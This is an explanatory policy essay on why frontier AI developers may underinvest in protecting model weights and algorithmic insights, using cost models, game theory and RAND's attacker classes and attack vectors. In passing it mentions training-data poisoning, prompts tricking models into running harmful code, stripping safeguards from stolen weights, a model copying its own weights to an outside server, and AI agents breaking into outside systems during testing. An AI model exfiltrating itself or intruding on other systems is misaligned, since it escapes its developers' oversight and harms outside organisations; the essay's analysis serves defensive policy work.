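# Security at frontier AI developers: why they may underinvest, and how regulation could set a standard that holds against China

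## What there is to steal, and who might steal it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at least as capable as the best of the time. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies close behind them include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). A model is a set of files, and most of the American companies keep the files for their best models on machines they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Anyone who copied those files could run the model without the company. Security at a frontier developer means preventing anyone from stealing or tampering with the model or the know-how behind it. This has become a matter of public policy because the possible thieves include the intelligence services of hostile states, and because a theft could do harm well beyond the company.

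### The weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes until mistakes become rare. The model's abilities come from these adjustments, not from instructions written by a programmer, and exist only as the values of the weights, which for a frontier model fill terabytes of storage.

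Producing those values is expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular kinds of work. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, reports single training runs with costs approaching $1 billion.

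A model's weights are kept in different places over its life. Training tends to happen on purpose-built computer clusters that the developer controls fairly tightly. The company then usually spends some months testing the finished model and using it internally. After release, copies have to go wherever there are chips to answer customers' requests. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in chip memory, that includes rented processors and shared data centres in many places. Because these copies stay the same across millions of requests, a thief who took the file in pieces over several weeks would still end up with a working model.

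Despite all this, the weights may be the easiest of a developer's secrets to guard. The standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024), gives two reasons. First, a file of several terabytes is slow to move, and moving it is easy to notice. Second, although many people and programs use the weights, very few need to read the whole file, so a company can make the rest go through an interface that answers questions without giving out copies. The model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) is harder to guard because it is much less information, and an engineer can memorise it.

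### What a copy is worth, and what the thief still lacks

To rebuild a frontier model, a rival needs the computing power, the training data and the methods. RAND argues that to use a stolen one, it needs only the architecture, which it might work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. A thief therefore avoids the cost of training, which an estimate cited by RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 11 trillion words.

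A thief can also run the copy without supervision. Many of a model's safeguards, such as its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, are part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards with further training. Other safeguards, such as software that monitors customers' requests, run on the developer's servers, which a thief does not use. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief also does not face the legal and commercial pressures that push a legitimate company to be careful.

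A thief who copies the model file still lacks much of what the developer has. One copy of a model runs on a modest number of chips, but serving a whole country, or running thousands of copies at once to do programming and research, takes data centres. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The thief also lacks the staff who know why the model came out as it did, and much of the software that turns a bare model into a product. The developer will have a better model within months, and the thief must then either build a successor alone or break in again. AI Frontiers adds that a rival that steals only released models will stay behind. To catch up, it would have to steal internal models soon after they are trained.

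Claims about how much a thief could gain vary a good deal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with the lead of about six months that 80,000 Hours reports, since a theft cannot erase more than the existing lead. The larger figure makes more sense if the thief starts far behind, or if the stolen model can itself do AI research. If the model can do so, AI Frontiers argues, China's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could turn a single theft into a lasting advantage. The strength of this argument depends on how far AI research can run without people, and on whether China could get the chips it would need.

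### Four ways for capability to reach a rival

Stealing the weights is one of four ways someone else can acquire a model's abilities. Securing the weights perfectly would leave the other three largely open.

One is theft of algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's work on weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Such insights are very valuable to a country short of chips. At that average rate, making up for a sixteenfold shortfall in computing power would take four halvings, so China would need insights about 32 months ahead of its own. Theft is unlikely to yield that much, because China's models are already close behind, but even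 part of it would help.

Insights are also harder to protect. They are in code on researchers' laptops, in documents and chat messages, and in people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing people familiar with the company, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. Securing the weights helps a little, because weights reveal some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as the base and add measures for insights found elsewhere.

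Distillation does not require a break-in. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. The technique is common, and it is legitimate when the developer owns the teacher or has permission to use it. The dispute is over developers who distill other companies' models without permission. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. They write that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement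 to it.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on China's progress. The advisory is more credible for being specific about companies and models, but at least one detail is odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until that August. The list can be right only if it covers later revisions of DeepSeek's models.

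Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because the student model learns from answers that the developer sends to paying customers. Developers can defend against distillation by spotting suspicious accounts and by hiding the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which makes especially good training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered this hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was internal to OpenAI, and it measured leaks of reasoning, not of final answers, which customers must receive for the product to be useful.

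Distillation is more limited than theft. A rival can distill only models that outsiders can query, so a model still in internal testing is safe from distillation unless an insider passes on its outputs. The rival must also train its own model, which usually gains only some of the original's capabilities, whereas stolen weights provide all of them immediately.

The remaining route is lawful. A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Most of the leading Chinese companies do this with their best models, Meta has done it with its Llama series, and OpenAI released two such models in 2025. Researchers and smaller companies gain a great deal, since they can study and adapt models they could never afford to train. But the developer cannot take the weights back, and once they are public there is no point in guarding any particular copy. Security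 matters to this route only because someone who stole the weights could publish them first, taking the decision away from the developer.

Open release also limits how long a secret stays valuable. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that holds, anyone will be able to download a rough equivalent of a stolen closed model within a year. A thief with commercial aims may therefore see little point in stealing one. But if the model can find unknown flaws in other people's software, a year of use without supervision could do serious damage, and defenders would lose the time they would otherwise have had to repair those flaws.

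### Security and safety

In *Why Security Comes First*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defines security as "the inability to be stolen or tampered with" and safety as "the absence of ...". Discussions of AI risk often conflate the two, but a model can have either without the other. For example, a model that behaves well can still be stolen if its server is badly guarded.

Tampering is a risk closely related to theft, because an intruder who can read the training systems may also be able to write to them. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 doctored examples to its training data.

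Brundage admits that his definitions simplify. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server, with no human thief involved, would be both an accident and a leak. But the distinction holds for most purposes, and he uses it to argue for starting on security early. One reason he gives is that nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place. He also expects AI systems to take over much of safety research in time, whereas secure chips, new data centres and staff clearances take years of physical and administrative work, however capable the software is. Neither reason shows that safety matters less, and Brundage does not claim that it does.

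### The thieves, and China's two roles

Possible attackers range from amateurs to the best-funded intelligence services, and RAND sorts them into five classes by what they can do. China is named most often, usually followed by Russia, but there are other candidates. In October 2026, NDTV reported, federal agents arrested a Saudi national who was then an engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, the attacker was an insider with legitimate access. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

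China is the state that American officials most often want developers to defend against. But the public accusations in both the September advisory and an April 2026 White House memo, reported in Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*, concern the copying of abilities through distillation. They are decent evidence that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models and will break terms of use to get them, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state has tried to take the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft by anyone.

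China is also America's competitor in AI. Its companies build good models with far fewer chips, and how closely they trail American companies affects what American politicians will accept. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On that view, any rule that slows American developers helps China, and strong security may well slow them. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays a Financial Times report in which Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, says stronger protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the models. According to the same report, these steps could hold back development.

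China is therefore both the main reason for strong security and the source of the main objection to it, which is that American developers could lose their lead. The two don't fully cancel out, because a successful theft would also hand China part of that lead. Anyone who sets a standard has to determine how strong protection must be to keep out an attacker like China, and whether a government can require that much without American developers losing their lead.

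## Why developers may spend too little on security

A government has little reason to set a security standard if companies would reach the right level on their own. Frontier developers already have reasons to guard their models, so anyone who favours a standard has to explain why those reasons are not enough. Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, offered a three-step explanation in January 2025. Any of the steps could be wrong even if the others are right.

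### Brundage's argument, step by step

A developer pays for its own security, but if it does too little, Brundage writes, the harm falls on a much larger group, "perhaps the country or world as a whole". Economists call this an externality. Because the harm falls on others, the company leaves it out of its own calculation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the idea with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might have been faulty. A driver who worries about brakes can buy another make, which gives Volkswagen a reason to fix them, but a pedestrian can't put that pressure on the company. If someone uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is in the pedestrian's position, since it may never have bought anything from the developer.

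A court could make a developer pay for the harm afterwards, but only up to what the company has. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that.

A company with lax security may also never learn that someone copied its model, Brundage points out, and if it does learn, the public may not. Either way, the company is hard to penalise. Askell and colleagues explain that markets reward safe products when buyers can judge safety in advance or see the harm later. But someone who buys an AI service can't inspect how the developer stores its weights, and after a theft the service works as it did before. Fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation depend on someone noticing the theft, but a rival that uses stolen weights to win customers hurts the developer even if the developer never finds out why sales fell.

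Brundage argues that a company that pushes hard on security when its competitors don't could slow its research and products and give those competitors an advantage in the market. How much particular controls slow the work is an engineering question, but expecting a delay is enough to give executives a reason to hold back on security.

How strong that reason is depends on how much a company gains by being first. According to Askell and colleagues, a leader may gain customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They concede that late entrants sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market. Their analysis covers what they call pessimistic scenarios, in which being first matters at least moderately. If being first matters little, a company loses little by taking its time.

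The first step alone would produce some shortfall, and the other two enlarge it. Brundage doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. He also believes that companies have weaker incentives for security than for safety, though he admits that a short essay can't do the comparison justice. His view is plausible, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice embarrasses its maker publicly, whereas a copied file can go unnoticed.

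### How much a company would choose to spend

The size of the shortfall depends on numbers, and a common way to organise them is the Gordon-Loeb model, named after Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives a plain account of it. Take a set of information, such as a model's weights. Let v be the probability that someone breaches it under present protection, and L the money the company would then lose, so that the expected loss is vL. If the company spends a further amount z, the probability falls to S(z). Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it to zero. The company's total expected cost is

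S(z) × L + z

and its best choice is the z that makes this sum smallest. At that point, one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Spending beyond it costs more than it saves. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

The original model counts only the company's own loss. A 2015 extension, which the University of Maryland reprinted in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), adds externalities, the losses that fall on other organisations and individuals. The best spending for society minimises the same sum with both private and external losses counted in L. A company that counts only its private loss spends less than is best for society.

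An example shows how far apart the two answers can be. All of its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer. Suppose the probability of theft is 0.3/(0.02z + 1), with z in millions of dollars. With no extra spending it is 30%. The first $50 million halves it to 15%, and halving it again takes another $100 million. For a loss of L million dollars, the best spending works out as

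z = 50 × (√(0.006 × L) − 1)

Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and would cost everyone, the company included, $50 billion.

| Loss that enters the calculation | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| The company's $2 billion, borne only when someone notices the theft (30% of cases) | about $45 million | 15.8% |
| The company's $2 billion, borne in every case | about $123 million | 8.7% |
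| Everyone's $50 billion | about $816 million | 1.7% |

Spending another $693 million on security, to go from $123 million to $816 million, is worthwhile for society because it cuts expected harm by about $3.5 billion, but not for the company, whose own expected loss falls by only $139 million. An executive who refused would be serving the shareholders correctly, so a company can underinvest without anyone being careless or ill-intentioned.

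The example leaves out delay. If every dollar of security also cost the company a dollar in sales lost to faster rivals, its best spending would drop from $123 million to about $72 million. Sales lost to another American developer hurt the company but are mostly a transfer within the country, so competition between American companies can widen the gap even when delay does the public little harm.

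The assumption of diminishing returns is more doubtful. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the 37% rule can fail when the model's assumptions don't hold. Each added security measure probably helps a little against petty criminals, but a partial defence may not stop a first-rate intelligence service at all, so protection may be worth buying only as a complete package. In the example, removing the 30% risk entirely is worth at most $600 million to the company. If the package costs $800 million, the company won't buy any of it, even though it would be worth up to $15 billion to society. A related result is that the best level of spending doesn't always rise with vulnerability. A company that thinks it is nearly defenceless against a state may sensibly spend its money on stopping ordinary thieves instead.

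The external loss, which is what people outside the company would lose from a theft, is the most important figure and the least certain. If outsiders would lose nothing, the level of security spending that is best for the company would also be best for society. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to estimate roughly how large such losses are in general. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, points out that nuclear and electric power offer precedents for the harm a company's lapse can do, but that AI offers few.

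Externalities can also lead companies to spend too much on security. Farrow and Szanton extend the model to attacks that move from one target to another. If stronger protection at one developer sends a thief to a competitor, part of the first developer's gain is the competitor's loss, and companies trying to be the harder target could together spend more than the public would want. This is a real possibility for frontier models, since a thief turned away by one company may find a nearly equivalent model at another. Present spending may still be too low, but an increase by one company may do the public little good unless the others also spend more.

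### When each developer watches the other

The Gordon-Loeb model considers one company's choice without accounting for its competitors' choices. Askell and colleagues start from the rivalry between developers. They say a developer "cooperates" when it maintains an acceptable investment in safety and security, and "defects" when it lets this investment fall below that level to gain speed. Cooperating companies still compete on everything else. If one defects, the others expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to defect too. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems.

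An example with two developers, each choosing high or low security, is enough to show the difficulty. The payoffs in the table below are again made up. A higher number is better for the developer that receives it, and the table is the same for both developers.

| What the developer and its rival do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose high security | 8 | 8 |
| It chooses low, the rival high | 9 | 7 |
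| Both choose low | 5 | 5 |
| It chooses high, the rival low | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better with low security whatever its rival chooses. It gets 9 instead of 8 if the rival chooses high security, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival chooses low. Both therefore choose low and get 5, although each would get 8 if both chose high. Promising to choose high doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise even when it is certain that the other will keep it.

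The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one payoff. Choosing low security against a careful rival now yields 7, less than the 8 from matching it, so each developer wants to do what the other does. Both choosing high and both choosing low are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on trust. If a developer believes its rival will choose high security with probability p, its expected payoff is 8p + 3(1 − p) from high security and 7p + 5(1 − p) from low security. High security is better when p is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, p would have to be above 2, which is impossible, so high security is never the better choice.

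In an assurance game, an industry agreement might be enough, provided that each company can see enough of the others' security to be more than two-thirds confident that it is high. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, and a regulator could do so by penalizing any developer with low security. A penalty above 1 makes low security against a careful rival worth less than the 8 that high security would bring, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty above 2 makes high security the better choice even against a careless rival. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, it has to double these penalties.

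It isn't obvious whether American developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Askell and colleagues think close competition makes matters worse, because a small gain in speed can then change who leads. They also note that companies interact repeatedly, and that a company gains less from cheating if it expects its rivals to retaliate. Repetition can therefore make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. But rivals can retaliate only if they notice the cheating, and weak security inside another company's data centre is hard to see from outside. Neither table includes a Chinese developer, which could gain if both American developers slowed down.

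If two developers have equally good models, a thief needs to steal only one, so strong security at one company does little to keep the capability from a foreign competitor unless the other's security is also strong. To the extent that the competitor harms the developers themselves, this favours an assurance game, in which each has more reason to invest if the other does. Other connections between companies have the opposite effect. In a thesis that combines the Gordon-Loeb model with a two-firm game, Lentso (2025) finds that when the firms' protection adds together, each relies partly on the other's and both spend too little. If the firms learn about each other over time, they reach that outcome more slowly but still reach it.

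Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies choose among degrees of security, not between two settings. A company may neglect security without deciding to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell who has broken it. Still, they plausibly explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early, haven't raced each other into selling unsafe medicines. Regulation, liability and buyers' reactions make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. For stolen weights, liability and buyers' reactions are both weak, for the reasons Brundage gives.

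### The case that companies will protect themselves

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge a good counterargument, though they argue that it may be insufficient. Developers already have market and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property, several leading ones have published security frameworks, and many have the money and skill to carry them out. The weights are among the most valuable things these companies own. Investors want exclusive products, and business customers want to know that a supplier can keep information confidential.

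*Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a study of the financial industry, argues that private companies wouldn't spend as heavily on security as they do if the benefits went mainly to the public. This spending shows that companies have some incentive to protect themselves, but not that the incentive is large enough. Banks are also a favourable case for this argument, because a bank can lose its own money when thieves break in.

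The gap narrows when the company itself has more to lose. If theft would cost it $10 billion in the worked example, with the total loss still at $50 billion, its best spending rises from $123 million to about $337 million. That is still less than half of the $816 million that the total loss would justify.

A developer's loss from a theft can be much smaller than the value of its weights, because it keeps its own copy and its customers. How much it loses depends on what the thief does next. A thief who publishes the weights or sells a cheap imitation could do severe commercial damage. An intelligence service that secretly runs the model to find flaws in other countries' software takes hardly any customers from the developer, so developers have the least commercial incentive to guard against the kind of attacker that governments worry about most.

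Concern for reputation motivates a developer to invest in security only to the extent that outsiders can see how secure it is. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* surveyed private companies and found that those that treated cybersecurity as an important part of their internal controls for financial reporting were more inclined to invest in it. The survey wasn't about AI developers, and companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to treat it this way. But the result fits the idea that companies spend more on what they must account for. Investors receive no comparable report on how well an AI developer protects its model weights.

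Published commitments are harder to assess. In a statement of its security approach for partner governments, OpenAI lists hardware-backed security and cryptographic safeguards, and promises to keep investing significantly in protection against insiders and supply chain weaknesses. OpenAI clearly expects governments to care about security, but the statement gives no budget and doesn't specify which classes of attacker the measures would stop. The company's Frontier Governance Framework also covers security risk management, but OpenAI says the document focuses on specific regulatory obligations, so it is better evidence that rules produce commitments than that markets do.

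Mitch and colleagues add that such frameworks differ in their thresholds and planned controls, and that voluntary ones don't bind the company, which can revise them. Not every company has accepted the need for them. They quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". A company that believes this has no reason to spend heavily on protecting against those threats.

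### What insiders report

There are theoretical reasons to expect companies to underinvest in security, but the argument also needs evidence that they do. Mitch and colleagues write that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress toward more powerful systems. This is the mechanism Brundage describes. But their source is a *Time* article from March 2024 about someone else's report, so the evidence is indirect and more than two years old. Former employees who criticise a company aren't a random sample of its staff, though current staff also have reasons to keep quiet.

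NDTV's report of broad access to project details at OpenAI also suggests that developers may spend too little on security. The report is more useful than a general complaint because it concerns ordinary access control. Any large company knows how to restrict who can read a project's code, so a failure to do so is hard to attribute to missing technology. Broad access could still be a sensible choice if it helps researchers work faster, in which case OpenAI would be trading security for speed.

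Much of the written support for this argument comes from three publications that are not fully independent of each other. Brundage wrote the 2025 essay and co-wrote the 2019 paper, whose three authors all worked at OpenAI at the time. Mitch and colleagues cite both works when they say that developers may see security as a costly constraint.

*AI Security Priorities* draws on a wider group of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its priorities include public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially", because states pose threats that no company can handle alone. This is close to a plain-language version of the Gordon-Loeb result. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that they could gain from some of the recommendations, so RAND had independent reviewers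 check for bias.

### Developers' own calls for common rules

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should want a rule that binds all of them, because each would accept a cost that its rivals also had to bear. OpenAI's public positions have moved in this direction, though unevenly and not mainly out of concern about theft.

In March 2025 OpenAI answered a US government request for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025), then its vice president of global affairs, proposed a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would give developers classified intelligence about threats, including Chinese economic espionage. Participating companies would also get protection from state laws on frontier model security, and he gave California's SB 1047 as an example. He was readier to accept requirements for data centres in allied countries, where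 he suggested controls on model weights, staff and computer systems that those governments would ideally coordinate.

That August, OpenAI (2025) published a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, favouring clear national standards over a patchwork of state rules. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework built on the state laws that had passed in the meantime. According to a passage quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI expects AI-accelerated research to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations. It is unusual for a developer to acknowledge so directly the pressure that Brundage's third step relies on.

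By August 2026 the company was asking California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). In September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory regulation based on what models can do, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". This is a large change from the "purely voluntary" partnership of 18 months earlier.

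This is limited evidence that OpenAI would protect its weights better if its rivals had to do the same, because Lehane does not say so in Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The article connects the September call to incidents in which developers' AI agents got into outside systems during testing. Lehane lists stronger cybersecurity alongside testing, incident reporting and monitoring of models. Even the notice requirement that OpenAI wanted in California concerns models that break into other organisations, which is a different problem from a spy stealing the weights.

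OpenAI may have other motives. Fortune cites an expert who saw possible self-interest in its request to California, since an established company may welcome rules that are harder for its competitors to meet. Lehane's proposal would cover only the handful of well-resourced frontier companies and exempt startups. That counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants to shut out small competitors, but a standard could still fit one large developer's existing practice and burden another's. OpenAI might also prefer a single federal rule simply because it would be easier to follow than many state ones. If the company supported a specific bill with costly requirements for securing model weights that it doesn't yet meet, that would be much better evidence that it wants to be bound along with its rivals.

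### What would show the argument wrong

Weak security alone doesn't prove that companies underinvest. Brundage himself reports expert opinion that developers are years from withstanding well-resourced attacks by countries like China and Russia, even if they try hard. Incentives don't explain why a company lacks protection that nobody can build yet. Better evidence of underinvestment would be existing measures that would make theft much harder but that a company leaves out because they cost money or take time. If outside inspectors with full access found few such measures missing, the argument that companies underinvest would be much weaker, and the remedy would be research rather than regulation.

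Evidence on spending could also count against Brundage's argument, which predicts that a developer will relax its security when a close rival catches up and will spend little on protection that mainly benefits outsiders. If companies in close competition kept strengthening their controls without a law or government contract requiring it, and independent tests showed that those controls could stop a state's operators, private incentives would be stronger than Brundage thinks.

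The harm to outsiders might also turn out to be small. If a stolen model let a hostile state do little that it couldn't do with the open-weight models of the time, a company that considered only its own losses would spend nearly the right amount on security. Developers would also have more reason to invest in security if they always discovered thefts and had to announce them, because customers, investors and courts could then make them bear more of the harm.

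The absence of any confirmed theft so far settles little. Good protection would produce it, and so would thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed.

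## Choosing the attacker to defend against

Neither a company nor a regulator can tell whether security is good enough without deciding whom it has to keep out. Measures that stop an amateur may hardly delay an intelligence service. The usual vocabulary for this decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways an attacker could reach a model's weights, asked experts how feasible each way was for each class, and used the answers to define five levels of protection. They didn't say which level a given model needs. Their method only estimates what it would take to keep out a given class of attacker, so someone else has to choose the class.

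### How the authors gathered their evidence

There is little direct evidence about the theft of weights. The closest precedents RAND cites are leaks of models made by Meta and the French company Mistral, which are poor evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would work. RAND therefore relied on expert judgement and on attacks against other kinds of computer systems.

The 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff at frontier developers, eight of them in security, and four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government officials specialising in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

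These interviews and published sources yielded a list of attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Most are on the list because someone has used them successfully against a real system. Others are there because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts reported real cases that had never become public.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The authors showed them the provisional scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another. The authors encouraged the experts to concentrate on scores they thought wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average. The authors overruled an expert only for calling an attack infeasible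 when that class of attacker had already carried it out.

This is a sensible way to pool what a small community knows. But few people outside government have seen a major state operation from the inside, so the scores for the strongest attackers probably depend on a handful of the 32.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each sets a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

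| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or, for the insider, significant access |
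| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

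Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes divide a continuum, and they describe operations, not organisations. A skilled hacker group that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, though it could run an OC3 operation if it concentrated on one target. A government can run operations of any class.

OC3 is an awkward category because it combines criminal gangs that have tools but no access with disgruntled researchers who are already inside and have few tools. RAND puts them together because defending against either takes about the same investment, but the measures only partly overlap, so a system built for SL3 needs both sets.

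The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. The biggest change at OC4 is that the attacker can use the powers of a state to tap communication lines, send agents in person and protect them from prosecution at home.

### The 38 attack vectors

RAND groups its 38 vectors into nine categories. Four of the categories, with 15 vectors between them, cover digital intrusion of the familiar kind.

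In the first category, the attacker runs its own code on the company's machines by exploiting a software flaw. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about. In Operation Triangulation, intruders used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. The second category is stealing logins, which is often easier. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by sending deceptive messages to particular employees. In the third, the attacker subverts the system that checks logins, as the SolarWinds hackers did when they forged the tokens that Microsoft's cloud uses to recognise its users. The fourth covers ways around the main defences, many of which the defender leaves open by mistake. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token granted more access than intended. A frontier model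 takes up terabytes, so a similar mistake could expose an entire model.

Five more vectors are specific to AI. Three are flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with that software before it reaches the developer, and prompts that trick a model into running harmful code. The fourth is distillation, and the fifth is model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights themselves from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. The experts' opinions on how hard it would be to recover the rest ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

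The remaining 18 vectors are mostly the business of spies and burglars:

- **Unusual access to data or networks (three vectors).** The attacker taps cables, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or crosses an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to get across air gaps over 15 years.
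- **Physical access (seven vectors).** Thieves posing as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed devices that recorded what staff typed. At the extreme, soldiers forced their way into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.
- **Suppliers (three vectors).** Hackers reached the payment data of the American retailer Target through the company that looked after its heating and air conditioning.
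- **Human intelligence (five vectors).** This category includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent in a job at the company. The charge against an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, if it is true and he was working for someone else, would be a case of it.

These precedents show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. A list of successful break-ins leaves out failed attempts and successes that nobody discovered.

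### Reading the feasibility scores

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. A technique succeeds if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't deliver them. These eight rows come from RAND's table of 38.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
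|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large, steady supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
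| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even an amateur has roughly a 50% chance of tricking an employee at a poorly protected company. A crime syndicate can usually find a zero-day, but it rarely has dozens in reserve, as a state might. A routine state operation has a 20–40% chance of crossing an air gap, and a top-priority one has a 60–80% chance.

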